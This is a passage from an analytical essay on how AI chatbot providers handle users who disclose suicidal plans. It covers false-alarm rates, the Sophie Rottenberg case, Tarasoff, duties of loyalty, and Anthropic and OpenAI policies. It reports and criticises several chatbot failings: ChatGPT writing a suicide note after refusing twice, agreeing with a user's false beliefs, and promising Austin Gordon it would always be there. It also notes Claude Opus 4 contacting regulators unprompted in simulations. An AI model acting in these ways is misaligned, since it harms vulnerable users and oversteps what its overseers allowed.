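A provider also has to find the right people among hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the number of weekly users at roughly 800 million, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

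Imagine software that catches 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. These two rates are illustrative, not OpenAI's. In one week, the results would be:

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 1,200,000 | 1,080,000 |
| No such signs | 798,800,000 | 7,988,000 |
| Total | 800,000,000 | 9,068,000 |

Only 1,080,000 of the 9,068,000 flags, or about 12 percent, would be correct. The software's error rate is low, but it screens 666 times as many people who shouldn't be flagged as people who should. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. ChatGPT has grown since then, but the share of correct flags doesn't depend on the number of users.

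False alarms would also add up over time. If a random 1 percent of regular users set one off each week, about 41 percent would set off at least one in a year. In practice, the software would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as novelists or nurses who write about suicide for their work.

Even a correct flag shows only that the conversation contained explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many people who write such things never attempt suicide, so a report may not help. The 0.15 percent figure may also be inaccurate, because OpenAI had to detect these rare conversations to count them.

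False alarms reduce *h* in the earlier calculation, because *h* is an average over all reports. If 12 percent of reports are correct, there are more than seven mistaken reports for every correct one, so the average is negative unless a correct report does more than seven times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. A mistaken email to a friend may cause only an awkward phone call, but a mistaken police visit can be frightening or worse. Cheon and colleagues add that if companies read fiction, jokes or venting as threats, people may hold back even when they need help.

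### What human reviewers change

A provider can have people check the flags before it tells anyone. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of the correct flags and dismiss 95 percent of the false ones. They would approve 972,000 correct flags and about 399,000 false ones, so about 71 percent of the reports would be correct, compared with 12 percent without review.

Reviewers can't catch anyone the software missed. In this example, the software misses 120,000 of the 1.2 million people with explicit signs, and the reviewers wrongly dismiss another 108,000. Reviewers may also find it harder to judge a stranger's messages than the example assumes.

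At five minutes per flag, reviewing nine million flags a week would take nearly 19,000 people working 40 hours each. A small team could cope only if the software flagged far fewer messages, for example only the most explicit ones, but it would then miss more people who only hint at what they're planning. Trusted Contact avoids much of this work because OpenAI has to consider a notification only for users who have chosen a contact.

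In the example, human reviewers would also have to read the messages of almost eight million people a week who had shown no explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The provider would report few of them, and most would never learn that someone had read their messages. But participants in the Ellie experiment feared being judged more when they believed a stranger was listening, even one who could do nothing to them. Human review could therefore make some users less willing to confide, even though it protects users from mistaken reports.

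## What does a system owe someone who confided because it seemed powerless?

In early November 2024, Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but really didn't want to, because it would destroy her family. Rottenberg was 29 and had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington. She had a therapist, but she told ChatGPT that she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from the therapist and didn't intend to tell anyone. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

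Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described what happened in The New York Times' *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). The family learned of the conversations that July, when Rottenberg's best friend thought to check her ChatGPT logs. Reiley later shared the nearly 1,800-page record with NPR, whose report MPR News published as *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

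Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for things like recipes, cover letters and puppy names. But she had also given it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it play a therapist called Harry. According to the television station WKBW, the prompt included instructions to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. ChatGPT still recommended a therapist, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line.

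In mid-December she told her parents that she was suicidal, but she described it as a passing crisis and told them not to worry. An alert in November would have reached them about a month earlier, and might have made them less willing to accept her reassurance. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to real people and might still be alive. But we can't know whether she would have told anyone.

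We also don't know how much ChatGPT's lack of power mattered to Rottenberg. Reiley's essay suggests her daughter may have feared being committed to a hospital. In the NPR report, Reiley stresses how ashamed her daughter was, and Rottenberg's message was about hurting her family. Speaking of users in general, Reiley told Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log* that many confide in chatbots because a chatbot "does not have the power to rat them out."

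### Honesty before the confession

Suppose the patient with suicidal thoughts starts talking to a man in the clinic's waiting room because she thinks he is another patient, when he is actually a psychiatrist who can admit her to hospital. He hasn't lied, but if he lets her go on, she is confiding in a psychiatrist without having agreed to. Likewise, if a person confides in a chatbot because she thinks nobody can read or act on what she types, and somebody can, she hasn't properly consented to the risk.

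Therapists deal with this by explaining the limits of confidentiality. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to discuss these limits at the start, unless that is impossible or inappropriate, and again when circumstances change. A client who hears the exceptions first can take them into account when deciding what to say.

It is harder to know when a chatbot should do this, because its conversations have no equivalent of a first session. Rottenberg moved gradually from recipes and fitness to her mental health. A notice about suicide would have seemed irrelevant when she was asking about dinner, and she might have forgotten it by November. A better time was when she set up the therapist, because she was then asking for a confidential relationship. The model could not guarantee one, because it had no control over what OpenAI kept or read.

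One objection to warning people that a system may send alerts is that the warning may silence those who have nobody else to tell. Defenders of honesty can reply that if the truth would have stopped someone from confiding, her decision depended on a mistake, and someone should correct it. This is a convincing argument about consent, but it doesn't help a person who stops typing and then has nobody to talk to. Still, a provider can't keep people talking for long by hiding its alerts, because news of the first ones will spread.

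Another objection is that people ignore warnings. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) reports interviews in which people who knew about the privacy risks did not always care about them. Some accepted the risks in exchange for access. Others cared but felt powerless, and one said, "There's nothing I can do about it."

Warnings are still worthwhile even though some people accepted the risk, because a warning is meant to let them choose. Warnings do less for people who were resigned to the risk. Someone who can't afford a therapist and has no friend to call at 2 a.m. has little real choice, however clear the warning is. She needs a more private option, such as a setting that deletes the conversation and keeps it out of training.

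An honest warning about who might intervene would probably not have stopped Rottenberg from confiding. OpenAI offered no alerts to relatives in 2024, so the warning would mostly have reassured her. But it should also have made clear that nobody who could help was likely to be listening, because some people who reveal a plan hope that somebody will step in, and they need to know if nobody will.

### Keeping the secret

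One reason to keep Rottenberg's secret is that she relied on the listener to keep it. She confided because the listener seemed safe, and she couldn't take back what she had said. Courts sometimes enforce a promise for a similar reason, when one person has acted on it and would suffer if the other broke it. Adults also ordinarily decide who learns about their health, and Rottenberg had made her decision clear.

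It is less clear whether anyone promised her secrecy. She pasted in the instruction to keep everything private, and a user can't bind a company by giving orders to its software. But the company decides which roles the software plays. If it lets the software pose as a therapist and tell users that their conversations are confidential, it has encouraged them to rely on that assurance and shares responsibility for the result.

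Respecting her wishes doesn't settle the matter either, because the two wishes in her November message conflicted. She wanted nobody to know, and she didn't want to die. A listener who keeps quiet respects the first wish but may fail the second.

Reliance matters most when a provider changes its rules. A person who confides in January under one policy can't take back what she said when the company adopts another in June. OpenAI made such a change when it loosened its criteria for police referrals. A provider that takes reliance seriously would announce the change in advance and generally apply it only to later conversations. An exception for danger to others is easy to defend, because the person threatened in an old message never agreed to the earlier policy.

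A provider's discretion also can't protect a conversation from someone who gets hold of the user's laptop. After Rottenberg's death, the people she had hidden her thoughts from read them, and Reiley gave them to a journalist. Reiley had good reasons, since she wanted to understand her daughter's death and warn other families. But a user who confides in a chatbot to keep something from her family may want to know how easily they could find it.

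### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

In her essay, Reiley asks whether OpenAI should have programmed Harry to report the danger to someone who could have intervened. Lawyers and therapists have debated a similar question since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*.

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, decided he was rational, and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

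Her parents sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court had called this a duty to warn in a 1974 ruling in the same case, so the final version gave therapists more ways to comply. California later limited their liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other states also impose a duty, while others only permit therapists to break confidentiality.

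Justice William Clark argued in dissent that the duty might lead to more violence, because patients would avoid treatment or hold back and therapists would have more people committed. The economist Griffin Edwards reported in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn were associated with about 5 percent more homicides. That increase seems too large to be entirely an effect of the laws, since people in therapy commit only a small share of homicides. Clark's concern is reasonable, but Edwards's finding isn't strong evidence for it.

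The *Tarasoff* duty concerns danger to other people. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had died by suicide argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them. A California appeals court refused to extend the duty to her case, but accepted that the psychiatrist owed her proper care, which could include steps to prevent her suicide. In the United States, the rules on alerting the authorities to a client's suicide plan vary by state, and a therapist may have other ways to respond, such as seeing the client more often or arranging a voluntary admission. Reiley's claim in her interview with Hepburn that therapists must alert the authorities when a client has a definite plan to die is therefore too sweeping for the country as a whole.

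A listener should try much harder to get a suicidal person's agreement before telling anyone than it would with someone who threatens to kill a neighbor. Tarasoff didn't know about the threat, so she could not protect herself unless someone told her. A suicidal person already knows about the danger, and if the listener alerts someone, she may lose her freedom, her job or her trust in the people who might help. An adult also has some right to decide what treatment she accepts, though that right is a weaker reason for silence when her crisis may pass or when part of her wants to live, as part of Rottenberg apparently did.

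### Can a chatbot have a therapist's duty?

A therapist can watch a client's face, ask about earlier suicide attempts and call the next day. A chatbot has only what the user types or uploads. It can't easily distinguish a plan from a scene in a novel, and if the user closes the window, it may never receive word of what happened. It would also raise far more false alarms than a therapist.

Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* also objects that Anthropic gives its model a professional's discretion without a revocable license or liability for bad decisions. This is a good reason not to let the model decide by itself whom to call, but a weaker reason to free the company from any duty, since a company can hire qualified reviewers and courts can hold it liable. Families of people who died by suicide have already sued several AI companies, though Rottenberg's parents chose not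 to.

The chatbot's limits also matter less in a case like hers. She had told ChatGPT more about her suicidal thoughts than she told her therapist, and had told it roughly when she planned to die. A listener doesn't need clinical training to see that this calls for another question. The chatbot's inability to follow up is partly a design decision, because a provider could have the model return to the subject the next day.

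NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs an organization for people with suicidal thoughts. She said ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. With a suicidal client, Whiteside would have started with the suicidal thoughts, asking what they had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before it. She also said ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to talk to her therapist or anyone else.

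None of this requires power over the user. A chatbot that can't contact anyone can still help her work out how to tell her therapist. OpenAI could therefore have done more to protect Rottenberg's life without revealing her secret, so reporting seems less like the only alternative to doing nothing.

Reiley suggests making users complete a safety plan before the chatbot gives any more "therapy". ChatGPT recommended such a plan to her daughter, in a list of six steps, and Reiley thinks the long series of bullet points made it easy to ignore. A compulsory plan would be harder to ignore, but a user could fill it with names she never intends to call, or move to another chatbot. Working through the plan one question at a time would at least avoid the long list.

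Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert at Johns Hopkins, would like a trained person to join the conversation. That person could ask questions, recognize fiction and arrange care, which would largely solve the problem of assessment. But this would also replace a listener who has little power over the user with one who may have a lot. The provider should therefore ask the user first and let her choose whether the trained person sees her earlier messages.

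Wilcox calls Trusted Contact, OpenAI's optional alert to an adult the user chooses, a small step in the right direction. She points out that users can open another account without a contact, and that they may feel worse if the person they choose declines. Rottenberg would probably not have signed up in November, when she was hiding her thoughts from everyone. After mid-December, when her parents knew part of the truth, they could have asked her to add one of them. The feature seems better suited to cases where the family already knows something is wrong than to those where nobody suspects it.

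### Loyalty to the person who confided

A company can keep a secret and still profit from it. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", which would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, whom the law obliges to act in another person's interest. Balkin argues that online companies, like doctors, invite trust and learn a great deal about people who know little about them and can't check what they do.

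Balkin accepted that companies may make money from personal data as long as they don't betray their users, and he did not want to give every website a doctor's obligations. But a chatbot that is told about a plan for suicide is in much the same position as a doctor, so the case for strict duties is stronger. A duty of loyalty would then forbid the provider to use the confession to choose advertisements, keep the user talking or train its models without her clear permission.

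In a 2019 reply to Balkin, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. They asked how the company could be loyal to users too if it earns more when they reveal more. Balkin answered that the law can put duties to users first, just as it can require a profitable factory to stop polluting. That would resolve the legal conflict, but the company would still have a financial incentive to get users to reveal more, so the rule would need outside enforcement.

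Model training is one example of this conflict. OpenAI trains its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and opting out doesn't affect data it has already used, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). Business customers' conversations are excluded by default, so a company with a legal department starts with more protection than someone in despair who has never opened the settings.

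Training on a log like Rottenberg's might help models respond better, and some users would gladly allow it if they thought it could help others. But users can donate their conversations only if someone asks them. The provider could ask separately, after the crisis, and treat silence as a no.

Companies can also profit, less visibly, from the time people spend talking. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business model behind general-purpose chatbots depends on keeping users engaged as long as possible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states the opposite aim, that models should benefit users, not maximize revenue or time spent on the service. Users can't check which account is closer to the truth. A useful test would be whether a chatbot encourages someone to end the conversation and call her sister when that would do her more good.

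A system loyal to its user can still alert others for the user's sake, as a doctor might call for help for a patient, but it can't do so to protect the company. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among OpenAI's goals, alongside preventing serious harm to users and others (OpenAI, 2025). The two goals can coincide, but a provider worried about lawsuits has a reason to alert too many people, and a mistaken alert mostly harms the user.

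### Warmth that draws out more than she needs to tell

When Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her for being brave enough to share them. In her interview with Hepburn, Reiley objected that there was no "me" to share anything with, and that telling a chatbot was the opposite of brave because it let her daughter avoid telling anyone who could help. She saw the conversations as a release valve that helped Rottenberg keep the secret.

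Reiley objects partly because the warmth was false and partly because it may have replaced a conversation with a person. A warm reply can also lead someone to reveal more, as ChatGPT users told Cao and colleagues. If someone tells a chatbot things she wouldn't type into a form, and the company gains more from those disclosures than she does, the company has taken advantage of her.

This doesn't mean a chatbot should ask less. Whiteside's questions would have drawn out more detail than ChatGPT's praise, but each would have helped identify what triggered the thoughts and what to do next. An invitation to "tell me everything" may only produce a longer transcript, while asking how a bad night began can help someone plan for the next one.

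A cold reply can make people ashamed of having confided, as some refusals did. Chatbots can be kind without claiming feelings or making promises. For example, "That sounds exhausting" describes what the person wrote, and they can judge whether it fits, whereas "I care about you" claims a feeling that the model may not have.

Promises are worse, because people may rely on them. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* describes Austin Gordon, who confided in ChatGPT for months before he died by suicide. When he wrote about wanting his former partner back, it replied, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do. I promise." ChatGPT should not have made that promise, because a provider can close an account or withdraw a model. We don't know whether the promise affected what Gordon did.

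ChatGPT was also too agreeable with Rottenberg. Reiley thinks it accepted her false beliefs, such as that people were disappointed in her, when a friend would have argued. According to the NPR report, it refused twice to write her suicide note, then wrote it when she asked a third time. Reiley's essay says Rottenberg asked it to improve a note. Either way, it isn't kind to give in to someone because she keeps asking.

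### What the model owes and what the provider owes

Only people and organizations can have legal obligations, so an obligation of "the model" means behavior that the provider ought to build into it. Distinguishing the model's obligations from the provider's is still useful, because some duties depend on what happens in the conversation and others on decisions the model has no access to or control over.

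| Duty | What the model should do | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Explain who may read or learn of the conversation, and admit what it doesn't know | Give the model accurate facts and announce changes before applying them |
| Keeping the secret | Not bring up the confession in unrelated tasks | Limit who can read it and how long it is stored |
| Protecting life | Ask about danger and about what stops the user from telling someone | Set the rules for alerts, employ qualified reviewers and answer for mistakes |
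| Loyalty | Encourage contact with other people | Keep confessions out of advertising, and out of training unless the user agrees |
| Restraint | Avoid promises it can't keep and questions with no purpose | Not reward the model for longer conversations |

Keeping the secret is a practical problem for a chatbot with a memory, because it can reveal the secret without anyone deciding that it should. If the patient's husband borrows her account to plan a holiday, the chatbot might suggest somewhere quiet and tell him this is because she has been feeling suicidal.

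Most importantly, the provider rather than the model should decide when to alert outsiders. A provider can compare cases, consult clinicians and correct its rules when they go wrong. The model has only one conversation to go on, and a user can fool it, for example by inventing a threat to get someone else into trouble. The model should, however, be able to explain what the provider has decided.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

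Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave. Anthropic introduced its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026.

Anthropic presents the constitution as advice on difficult tradeoffs, such as balancing honesty with compassion and the protection of sensitive information. It wants Claude to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them," which counts against going behind a user's back. But Anthropic's announcement of the constitution doesn't discuss emergencies or reporting a user, and Anthropic says there that it generally prefers judgment to fixed rules.

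Judgment may be a poor basis for confidentiality. Anthropic acknowledges that fixed rules can make a model's behavior more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps some for especially high-stakes matters. Someone deciding whether to reveal suicidal thoughts needs that predictability, because a promise to use good judgment doesn't tell her whether her husband will find out.

Anthropic also wants Claude to put human oversight above even its own ethical judgment for now, because current models can make mistakes or act on false beliefs. The same concern is a reason not to let a model contact a relative or the police on its own initiative. Claude Opus 4 contacted regulators this way in simulated workplaces.

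OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which OpenAI organized its rewrite. Models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes following relevant professional norms. A therapist's norms include both confidentiality and its exceptions, so telling a chatbot to act with care doesn't settle what it should do when someone confides in it.

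The Spec is more definite about private information. Its highest-level rules, which users and developers can't override, now put more emphasis on not exposing it, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under the new guidance on memory, the model should also use what it knows about a user without revealing private details, which would cover the husband planning a holiday.

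Mowshowitz quotes a passage that uses an angry email as its example but also bears on emergencies. According to the passage, a model may help a user reflect on what she would want after more thought, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision she has already made. If she is suicidal, this means the model can't treat the gratitude it expects from her next year as permission to tell her family tonight. Minimizing harm favors telling her family, and a rule for angry emails may not be right when someone could die.

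An earlier version of the Spec, from February 2025, was clearer about reporting by the model itself. The model was supposed to offer safety advice and emergency hotlines to people in imminent danger, but never take direct action to prevent harm outside the conversation. Mowshowitz found the latest version similar in philosophy and practice to the one before it, so OpenAI probably still doesn't want the model to call anyone on its own.

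Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and Claude's constitution as more concerned with character. The Spec's rules should make it easier to predict what a model will do with a secret. But both documents apply to the model, not the company's staff. OpenAI's reviewers can alert a trusted contact even if the model never contacts anyone. Anthropic also warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports.

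### "Will you tell anyone?"

Suppose the patient with suicidal thoughts opens a chatbot whose provider follows the practices OpenAI has described for adults. She hasn't chosen a trusted contact. She types that there is something she has never told anybody, and asks, "Will you tell anyone?"

An honest chatbot could reply: "I can't contact anyone myself, but this chat isn't secret. The company that runs me checks messages for signs of danger, and a trained employee may read yours. You haven't named anyone for it to alert. Its practice has been not to call the police when an adult is a danger only to herself. It may call them if other people are in danger, and its rules could change. A court could order it to hand over what you write. You can decide how much to tell me. Are you safe right now?"

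This answer is longer than "no" because "no" would be false. It explains what the chatbot can do before what the company can do, because she asked about the chatbot and might otherwise assume the two are the same. The question about her safety comes last, and she can continue without answering it. The chatbot can give this answer only if the provider supplies the facts and keeps them current, since a model that guesses may claim powers it lacks or deny ones the company has.

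If she had named her sister as a trusted contact, the chatbot should change its answer and tell her that the company may let her sister know that self-harm came up, but would not pass on what she wrote.

She replies that she has been thinking about suicide but isn't going to act on it tonight, and that she doesn't want her clinician to know. The chatbot shouldn't respond with six bullet points. It could write, "I'm glad you told me that you're not going to act on it tonight. What worries you most about your clinician knowing?"

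A small problem with this reply is that "I'm glad" claims a feeling. "Thank you for telling me" would acknowledge what she said without claiming one. The question matters most because the next step depends on her answer. If she is ashamed, it may help to hear how many people have had such thoughts and found someone to tell. If she is afraid of upsetting her husband, the chatbot could help her think about whom else to tell first.

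She answers that she is afraid of being locked up. The chatbot could then write, "I can't promise what your clinician would do. Many people talk to a clinician about suicidal thoughts without being sent to hospital. Before you say anything about yourself, you can also ask about the rules, for example, 'When would you have to tell someone else what a patient says, or send her to hospital?' Would you like to practice asking that?"

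This gives her the same chance to learn the limits with her clinician that she just had with the chatbot, and leaves the decision to her. If she agrees, the chatbot can help her write two sentences to take to her next appointment, and ask what she will do if the thoughts get worse before then.

If she writes instead that she may attempt suicide tonight, the chatbot should set the planning aside and say, "This is an emergency, and I can't send anyone to you. Please call 988 or emergency services now, or go to someone who can stay with you. Who is closest?" It needn't begin by listing everything a crisis line might do, because that would waste time and could discourage her from calling. But if she asks whether 988 can send the police without her consent, it should say that this can happen when staff believe a caller's life is in immediate danger, and then ask again who could be with her.
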